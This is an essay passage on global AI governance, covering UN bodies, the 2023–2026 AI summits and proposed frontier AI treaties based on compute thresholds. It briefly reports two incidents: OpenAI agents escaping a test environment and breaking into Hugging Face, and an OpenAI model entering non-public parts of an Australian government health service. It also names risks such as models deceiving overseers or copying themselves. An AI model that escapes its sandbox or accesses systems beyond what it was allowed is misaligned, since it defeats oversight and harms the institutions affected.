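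The help with testing has a substantive link to safety, but open-source AI is harder to judge. It lets more people inspect and adapt models, but anyone who downloads a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A frontier treaty might therefore have to restrict open-source AI, which the South Centre wants the UN to promote.

Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries went further and asked for common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate negotiations under which richer countries carry heavier duties (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). They wanted a global facility for public computing power, in which a central hub would coordinate research centres for developing countries. They also called for a worldwide pause in selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such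 as spyware and autonomous weapons. The pause would be a real restriction, but only on particular uses of AI. Limiting the most capable general models would need separate rules.

Differentiated duties would be awkward in any security agreement. The ozone treaty let developing countries delay their cuts because a late phase-out did limited harm. In an agreement on frontier AI, a ten-year delay for some members would give developers a reason to build in those countries, and China, which is grouped with the developing countries at the UN, already has some of the strongest developers in the world.

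The Dialogue had no power to grant these requests and did not decide any of them. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Members expect its new co-chairs to work towards "common understandings" on priorities.

### Frontier risk at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council, convened ministers to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes expert knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

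The meeting is a useful comparison with the Dialogue because its agenda was narrow and its host, unlike the Dialogue, can impose legal obligations. Nothing under discussion required a development fund. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways to verify what models can do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting one.

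The United States still refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, he added that the country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control and that other governments should regulate for their own people, as America would for its own. He supported a smaller role for UN bodies, in which they would share best practices and help countries build domestic capacity, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

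Kratsios's "drift" differs from the mission drift that worries critics of bundling. He feared that a discussion forum would gain the power to regulate, and he had little objection to it discussing training or skills. By that standard, even an efficient inspectorate that never left its mandate would be dangerous, while a forum that spent two days on digital divides would be harmless.

China's Fu Cong argued for both more AI governance and wider access in the same speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and called AI a "shared asset for all humanity" that should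 not become a rich people's game. He invited other countries to join China's initiative on AI governance.

China's position appeals to most UN members, and taking it required little of China. China and the United States can each veto a binding Security Council decision, so as long as the United States refuses one, China can support regulation without testing how much it would accept itself. The United States objected to governing AI through the UN, but not to every narrow arrangement between governments. That September, it was willing to agree with China on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

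### The Russian draft of November 2026

Two months later Russia brought a draft to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-point text, whose title expressed support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. It opposes a monopoly on AI by a small group of countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It also requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, a phrase much like one in the American resolution of 2024.

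The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Sources disagree on the number of abstentions, which does not affect the result. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42, the figure Russian officials used. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure seems more likely because it brings the number of states voting or abstaining to 183, almost the same as on two other texts that day, on trade (184) and on sand and dust storms (183), while 42 would bring it to only 178. However, the trade text also drew exactly 47 abstentions, so somebody could have copied the number by mistake.

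The stated reasons were mostly about procedure:

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the European Union | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process in advance |
| Britain | Against | The text lacks consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
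| Mexico | For | Members should respect the mandates that the Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured resources for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue |

Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China voted in favour, according to Russian press reports. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay voted against. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, told RIA Novosti that the Western objections were tricks to delay important decisions. He said his supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them.

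The development content alone doesn't explain the 57 votes against, and Western governments may have had reasons they preferred not to list. They had accepted much the same ideas about access and capacity in China's 2024 resolution. A year before the Russian draft, only the United States and Argentina opposed the committee's text on information technology for sustainable development, with Israel abstaining, according to a United Nations voting record. One obvious difference is that Russia sponsored this draft during its war in Ukraine. Another is that the earlier AI texts had passed by consensus, while this one went to a vote over open objections.

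Norway's vote shows that a state could oppose the draft and still support international control of AI. Two months earlier, Norway had helped launch an appeal for an institution that could verify frontier AI, a stronger demand than anything Russia proposed.

The 79 votes for the AI draft match the number Russia won in 2019, against 60, for the resolution that began the cybercrime negotiations. That resolution set up a committee to write a treaty, but the AI draft sets up nothing. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026. Nearly all the same states vote there, and a text of this kind normally needs only a simple majority of those voting for or against, so the Western bloc cannot stop it without persuading some states to change their positions.

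### More topics, very little power or money

AI's place on the UN agenda has grown very fast. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned it, against five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Powers and budgets have hardly moved:

| Text or body | Subjects | What it can do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum, 2005 | Nearly all internet policy | Hold discussions | Mostly voluntary |
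| American and Chinese resolutions, 2024 | Safety, rights, skills and access | Recommend | None |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Connectivity, internet, data, rights, AI | Recommend and start new talks | A request for voluntary options |
| Scientific Panel, 2025 | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI | Publish assessments | UN support and voluntary gifts |
| Global Dialogue, 2025 | Safety, capacity, openness and human rights | Hold a yearly meeting | UN support and voluntary gifts |

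Mishra and Manger report that the UN office supporting the Panel and the Dialogue had secured only a handful of permanent posts by late 2025 and relied heavily on donations. They warn that technology companies could use donations to buy influence or privileged access to new markets. Depending on these companies is risky for a body whose subjects include them, but the alternatives are poor. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, and the UN says it largely follows a plan to cut resources by 15% and staff by nearly 19%. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026).

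Under these conditions a global AI fund would need new donors, and the Bridgetown declaration named none. Every major AI text since 2024 has mentioned "capacity building" for developing countries, but none has led to assessed payments like those that supported the ozone treaty.

The shortage of money also limits mission drift, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has inspectors or a budget that anyone could divert. The limited evidence suggests that the wide remit hasn't displaced safety. In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on the risks of AI agents, which described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in July and broken into the software platform Hugging Face.

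Delay is the clearest drawback of a broad mandate, though breadth may not have caused it. Members spent 2024 and 2025 agreeing on bodies that first met or reported in 2026. A narrower mandate might have been quicker to write, but much of the argument was about the choice of experts, the role of outside groups and the place of the UN itself. States would have had those disputes even over a panel that studied only frontier risk.

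### Whose participation breadth bought

Developing countries offer the strongest case that adding issues increases participation. Mishra and Manger call the Dialogue the first truly global platform, bringing in more than 100 countries that the main earlier processes, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, had largely left out. The Group of 77 named capacity building and an equal voice as its priorities before it gave its support. But these countries already belong to the UN, so most of them might also have attended a forum with a narrower agenda. The added subjects probably won their willingness to set up the new bodies and to defend them, as African states defended the Pact in 2024.

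European governments joined mainly because they wanted independent science and a role for groups outside government, and they accepted the development themes with little difficulty. China wanted those themes for their own sake, or at least for the diplomatic support they bring, and needed no inducement to join a forum where its main rival is one of 193 members.

A broad agenda did not keep the United States behind the UN's work on AI. The United States helped to write the broad consensus of 2024 and let the Panel and Dialogue pass in 2025, then opposed the Panel's members, the military AI text, the idea of global rules at the Security Council and the Russian draft. What it opposed ranged from very broad to quite narrow, and its main complaint, except about the Russian draft, was that the UN would gain control. The change of president explains this shift better than the breadth of any agenda.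 A shorter UN text would not have satisfied an administration that objects to UN authority, and more development money would have given it nothing it wanted.

All of these cases also call for caution because membership of the Dialogue imposes no inspections, limits or dues. In the invented example of four states, the poorer two needed a fund to offset the burden of inspections. The development themes had no such burden to offset, and they helped to win agreement only to hold discussions. No UN vote has yet tested whether the same governments would open a data centre to inspectors in return for the same themes, or even for a real fund.

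Zambia's abstention suggests that development language without funding is becoming less effective even for this purpose. Zambia was a leader of the Compact negotiations and had a larger stake in the process than most countries. It abstained on a text full of development language because nobody had secured the money for poorer delegations to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Travel, staff and preparation for that two-day meeting in New York would cost a tiny fraction of what a global AI fund would.

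## The AI summits: from safety at Bletchley to development in New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits outside the UN. Each had a different host and ended with a non-binding declaration. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was about dangers from the most capable models. The fourth, in New Delhi, was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, and its declaration did not mention catastrophic harm. Ninety states endorsed it, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Supporters of issue linkage could cite the increase as evidence that development themes attract participants, while opponents could cite the change in the declarations' content as evidence of mission drift.

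| Summit | Endorsers | Notable absentees | Main themes | On severe risk | Commitment that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Russia, South Africa | Frontier safety, with mentions of bias, privacy and development | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | China, Brazil | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Names help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight | An ambition to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
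| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | Access, open models, jobs, energy, trust | Nothing specific; notes earlier safety pledges | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN farming fund | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | Access, growth, skills, science, efficiency | Nothing | None with a date or a sum of money |

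The Seoul row describes the ministers' statement. Only ten countries and the EU signed the separate leaders' declaration. The Paris count comes from the first published list.

### How each host set the agenda

Britain called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit's declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers fairness, bias and privacy as well as safety, and welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. Britain may have included the passage on developing countries to please guests such as India and Kenya, though the declaration doesn't show who asked for it.

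South Korea, which hosted the second summit with Britain as co-chair, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The summit texts, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), call the three "interrelated goals". Innovation included easier access to AI resources for start-ups and more efficient chips, which suited a country with a large chip industry. Inclusivity included training and joint research with developing countries. The language on safety also became more precise. Countries at Bletchley had warned of catastrophic harm in general terms, while the ministers in Seoul described specific abilities that could make a model a severe risk, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself without permission.

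France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), stresses "the need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" in AI. It also promotes open models and opposes market concentration. Both positions suited France, whose best-known AI company, Mistral, releases open models and competes with much larger American firms. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that France, India and Germany were among the countries that launched a platform for public interest AI. The statement's short paragraph on safety praises the first two summits and then turns to the effects of AI on information. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the safety framing but thought that leaders had wasted a chance to improve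 global governance.

India was the first host from the Global South. Its declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, of which security is one and "democratizing AI resources" is another. This agenda addressed a complaint, made by the South Centre, that the many earlier high-level meetings on AI had marginalised developing countries' priorities. AI companies also made new pledges in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. The second pledge addressed AI's poor performance in smaller languages, which is a common complaint in developing countries.

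But the summit provided no money for these aims. The declaration did not mention the $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for at the summit.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign in Paris, the Law Gazette noted. Its vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that his government wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". According to DW, President Macron replied in his closing speech, after Vance had left, that he also wanted to cut red tape but that AI needed some regulation.

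Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied it was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

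Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a change of policy. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

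Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. This makes Britain's official explanation look weaker, because the new text was no clearer about global governance and contained even less about national security.

The wording helps explain the American change. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned AI panel and dialogue, and mentioned human rights, gender equality and market concentration. In New Delhi, governments left all of that out, promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The voluntary wording already appears in a draft of 10 February that EU governments received, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so it was not a last-minute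 concession.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, still told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and complained that the UN's Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. If so, the United States came back because other governments had removed issues, much as it signed the Council of Europe's convention after negotiators softened the rules on private companies. This is an inference, since Washington never published its objections to the Paris text. Critics called the resulting declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn.

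### Is this issue linkage?

No government appears to have publicly refused to accept a summit text until the others added a subject it wanted. The evidence on the law of the sea and the ozone treaty was persuasive because governments did this in those negotiations.

The lists of endorsers don't show that adding topics brought states in, either. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda endorsed all four texts, so the safety agenda at Bletchley had not kept them away. When South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, Brazil, China and Ireland dropped off the list, and Mexico and New Zealand joined it. China attended the Seoul talks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

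The large increases came in Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts also invited far more countries. Britain had deliberately kept its summit small. Comparing 28 with 90 therefore mixes the effect of the agenda with that of the guest list.

Between Paris and New Delhi, the list of endorsing states gained 39 countries and lost seven. The newcomers include Ethiopia, Tanzania, Bolivia and Fiji, which fits the idea that development themes appeal to poorer countries, but they also include the United States, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Six of India's neighbours joined, including Nepal and Sri Lanka, but Pakistan did not, which suggests that relations with the host mattered. Nigeria had endorsed all three earlier texts and South Africa had endorsed the Paris one, but neither is listed as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which paid the most attention to development.

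Four other explanations account for much of the change.

The first is a change of government, which best explains the American refusal in Paris. Under President Biden, the United States had signed a Seoul declaration that promoted gender diversity, environmental sustainability and the UN's development goals. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his representatives rejected a text with similar themes.

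The hosts' priorities explain the choice of topics at least as well as demands from other states do. Each host promoted topics that suited its industry or diplomacy, and the next host could change them because the summits have no permanent secretariat or founding treaty. India acted on a demand shared by many developing countries, but it also held that demand itself and did not need to bargain with anyone before putting it on the agenda.

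Commercial interest gave governments and companies a reason to attend, but it is less clear whether it gave them a reason to endorse the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Brookings thought the event was more like a trade show than a policy conference. In his speech, Kratsios offered American AI systems to other countries, with technical volunteers and loans from several US agencies to help poorer buyers. Countries could take up these offers without accepting any limit on AI, so they were not side payments for a security agreement. The offers may make such payments less attractive later, because a government that can already buy American systems with American loans has less need for a treaty that offers access.

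Finally, endorsing a non-binding text requires little of a signatory. EU governments approved the Paris statement through a written procedure that began on 5 February 2025 and ended the following evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration within three days of its publication, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The text was already final, so they could not have obtained new topics in exchange for joining. No parliament had to ratify either text, and no inspector would check whether signatories did what they had endorsed.

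The summits' agenda therefore widened mostly without issue linkage. Some governments may have come to New Delhi because of the development themes, but nobody asked them to accept a safety obligation in return.

### What became of the safety work

The leaders' declarations moved away from the first summit's purpose. If a declaration counts as a summit's main decision, this meets the definition of mission drift, because the New Delhi summit produced no decision on the severe risks that the Bletchley summit was meant to address. The technical work was always more separate from the declarations, and most of it continued.

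The International AI Safety Report, which began with the Bletchley summit, reviews the science on what advanced AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. Yoshua Bengio leads its international group of experts. An interim version appeared before Seoul and the first full report before Paris. The next edition came out shortly before New Delhi, where Bengio presented it. According to Brookings, this edition discusses AI agents, tests for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. The report continued alongside the summits' wider agenda, but leaders paid it little attention, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it.

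National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first ones around the time of Bletchley, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared their intention to build a network of these institutes. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the same governments had backed safety testing with AI companies in a side agreement at Bletchley. China was in neither group. Practical work on testing therefore started among a small group of governments while the larger summit was still about safety, and it could continue without 90 endorsements.

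The institutes have changed more than the report has. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Brookings says it still convenes the international network. The American center also runs a new initiative on technical standards for AI agents, which Kratsios presented in New Delhi as part of a programme to support American exports. This is a modest sign of drift towards promoting industry, but it came from a change of policy in Washington, not from demands by developing countries.

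The companies' promises were the most concrete result of the Seoul summit. Sixteen firms from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published frameworks by the deadline, but some other signatories did not. Anyone can check a published framework, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company would stop work on a model, because the company itself judges when the risk has become too great.

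Companies were slow to keep promises before the agenda widened. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report on four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Three had not yet given the British institute access. This was a month before Seoul, so competition from development themes cannot have been the cause. A simpler explanation is that the promises were voluntary.

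The clearest loss was the governments' own work on risk thresholds. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries had set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit on when a model's risks would become severe. A threshold might have specified how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before its developer had to add safeguards. The Paris statement contains no such proposals and does not explain their absence. The scientists behind the Safety Report and some companies continued to work on thresholds, but governments no longer treated them as a task for the summit. The wider agenda may have made it easier to drop the goal quietly. But the ministers had stated only an ambition, and the change of government in Washington could have stopped a common threshold anyway.

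### The next summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The Swiss event has the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and should cost about six million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will be responsible for carrying out the summit's aims.

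The stated priorities of the Geneva summit in June 2027 are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN conference in Geneva on practical uses of AI. Switzerland also wants to emphasise developing countries' participation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Safety will be more prominent than it was in New Delhi, but the published plans include no inspections, limits on models, or fund.

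The South Centre wants the Geneva summit to review what happened to the promises made at earlier summits. The Centre is mainly concerned with developing countries, but such a review would also have to cover the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The summits have never had a regular procedure for asking governments whether they kept their promises.

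## Proposed frontier AI treaties: whose participation is needed and what would buy it

No binding global treaty on frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe's convention is open to countries outside Europe, but it doesn't limit training or authorize inspections of developers. Researchers have designed stricter agreements, most of which offer governments something for joining. The two leading AI powers have gone no further than a plan, announced in September 2026, to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

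### Who holds the chips

Most of the proposed treaties rely on controlling computing power, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that few countries can make. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. South Korean companies supply most of the high-speed memory, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and tools that chip factories can't easily replace. China makes AI chips too, but export controls keep ASML's best machines out of its factories. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China "probably many years behind" in chips, though he had an interest in claiming that the controls work.

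The finished chips are concentrated as well. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the large AI clusters they identified, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough. Nearly all the leading developers are also in these two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese and release many models that anyone can download.

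A company can also rent chips in a country where it has no data centre. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from doing this. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The list suggests which countries Washington would want in any agreement to stop evasion.

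### How the threshold decides who must join

Training limits are usually set by the number of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in several proposals and laws. The table adds the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to reach each threshold in 29 days, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. The costs are for the chips alone, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

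| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty | 1 | $31,000 |
| 10²³ | Bilge's proposed treaty | 100 | $3 million |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others' proposal | 1,000 | $31 million |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal and the EU's AI Act | 10,000 | $310 million |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 100,000 | $3 billion |

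Depending on the threshold, crossing it may lead to a report to the government, an audit or a ban. The level of the threshold also largely determines whose participation an agreement needs. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it needs the United States, China and the few other countries where American or Chinese companies, or a very rich government, could assemble 100,000 chips. At 10²⁴, a middle-income country could break the rule with a medium-sized data centre. At 10²¹, a university department could break it with one machine, so the agreement would need almost every government.

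Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so a threshold high enough to keep membership small will gradually let more dangerous models through. Members could lower the threshold, but they would then need more countries to join. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's suggestion that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which a conference that works by consensus could hardly do.

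Stopping the spread of dangerous systems requires a different list of states. The chip-making countries matter most, even those with no frontier developer, because any one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could seriously weaken the controls by selling freely. Taiwan would be hard to include because it is not a UN member and China would almost certainly refuse to let it sign a treaty as a state. Diplomats have worked around this before. The IAEA has long inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan through an arrangement with the United States.

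China's participation is also necessary for this second aim, because China makes its own chips and its companies publish strong models. Once a company has published a dangerous model, export controls on chips can limit how many copies people run, but they can't get the model back.

Incident reporting will eventually need nearly every country to take part, but the developers' home governments are needed first because they can require companies to disclose what happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The harm was in Australia, but an American company held the logs that could be used to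 explain it. Australia would have learned nothing about the incident through a reporting channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Six designs and what they offer

Three of the proposals use trade or chips to attract members. The earliest is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others. The other two are Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and Cullen O'Keefe's club of American allies, in *Chips for Peace* (2024). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, lists possible benefits without proposing a treaty. The conditional AI safety treaty of Scholefield and colleagues and the draft superintelligence agreement focus on the controls.

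| Proposal | What a member gets | Where the benefit sits | Powers over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and others | Trade with other certified countries | Market access | A world body audits national regulators, who oversee developers |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Market access | A world agency certifies national rules, and exporters refuse chips to the rest |
| Chips for Peace | A share in AI's benefits | Members' own programmes and market access | National safety rules and joint export controls |
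| Dennis and colleagues | Computing power, AI services or revenue | Any of the three, depending on the benefit | None for money, close monitoring for chips |
| Conditional treaty | Assurance that rivals face the same oversight | No fund in the core design | Safety institutes audit developers and can pause their work |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Closely tied to the control body | Bans on large training runs and some research, with inspectors at the chips |

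Trager and others proposed an organisation that would certify countries by checking whether their governments had adopted and enforced the agreed safety rules. The UN's civil aviation agency similarly audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to inspect airlines. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

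The import ban resembles the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, but it would be harder to apply. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for a banned gas, but they can't tell whether an uncertified AI system wrote the software in its control panel. The ban on chip sales is much easier to enforce, and Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on it. The agreement, which he models on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, would bar countries without certified rules for frontier AI from importing advanced chips.

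Neither of these designs has a fund that could take money away from inspections, which removes one cause of mission drift, but both could still drift through the conditions for certification. Suppose the certifying body starts with three requirements on model testing and security, then Europe asks for a fourth on discrimination and developing countries ask for a fifth on workers. If both are added, a country with good safety rules might lose its chip supply over its labour law, and the body would be using a power meant for security for another purpose.

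O'Keefe proposes a club that would start with the countries that control the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting them. He took the idea from President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. Membership could spread from governments that already cooperate on export controls, so the club could start without a world conference. But China, the second-largest AI power, would start outside the club, so a limit on training would mostly bind the United States.

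The conditional treaty has a deliberately small agenda. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the importance of global inequality and risks to jobs and the environment, but leave them out because the proposals they reviewed don't directly apply to these issues. Auditors would check models above a computing threshold, along with their developers' information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This power goes well beyond any the existing institutes have, and a government would be letting foreign officials help decide whether its leading company may continue. The proposal treats incentives as a supporting process, alongside auditing and verification.

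Some of the other plans in their review would have the control body itself provide the benefit. Bilge's treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory, which would also study safety, and Miotti and Wasil would do the same above 10²⁴. Every member would have a stake in the only laboratory allowed to build the strongest models, which is a generous offer to countries with no chance of building such models themselves. But if the laboratory fell behind schedule or needed more money, members would have a reason to relax the safety rules or to move staff from checking models to building them.

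### What the superintelligence agreement would require

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that existed in 2025 had been trained with several times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

On the same assumptions as the table, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore secretly start a run that needed approval, but it could not realistically complete a forbidden one. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these could cut the five years to months. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Controlling research in this way is far more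 intrusive than counting chips, and no large group of states has ever accepted similar controls in exchange for money from a fund.

The inducements are modest compared with those powers. The draft mentions security guarantees only in general terms, as "security", and says members could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Reluctant states could face economic sanctions. The proposers expect most other countries to follow if the United States and China lead, and they may be right about small states that depend on one or both. They also admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

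Their estimates explain why both leading powers are necessary. A pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country reached the frontier. These are guesses from 2025, but even if both are wrong by a factor of two, the American and Chinese signatures would matter far more than all the others at first. Other countries would need to join later, so a treaty could start with two members if it gave them time to recruit more.

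Neither the United States nor China wants what a development fund provides. The United States, which told the Security Council in September that it rejects global control of AI, would mainly need proof that China was restraining itself. China might accept advanced chips or an end to export controls in exchange for joining, but either would help it train the systems the treaty was supposed to limit. Chips that report how they are being used might reduce this conflict, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that has physical possession of them and strong reasons to try.

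### Which benefits are safe to share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit sharing. Rich states can provide the resources for building AI, such as chips and data. They can also provide access to finished systems or transfer part of the money made from AI.

The kinds of benefit differ in how much control the giver keeps. For example, a treaty fund might give a country 1,000 H100s for hospitals and universities. By the earlier arithmetic, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit, in a month. A later government might use them that way even if the present one never would.

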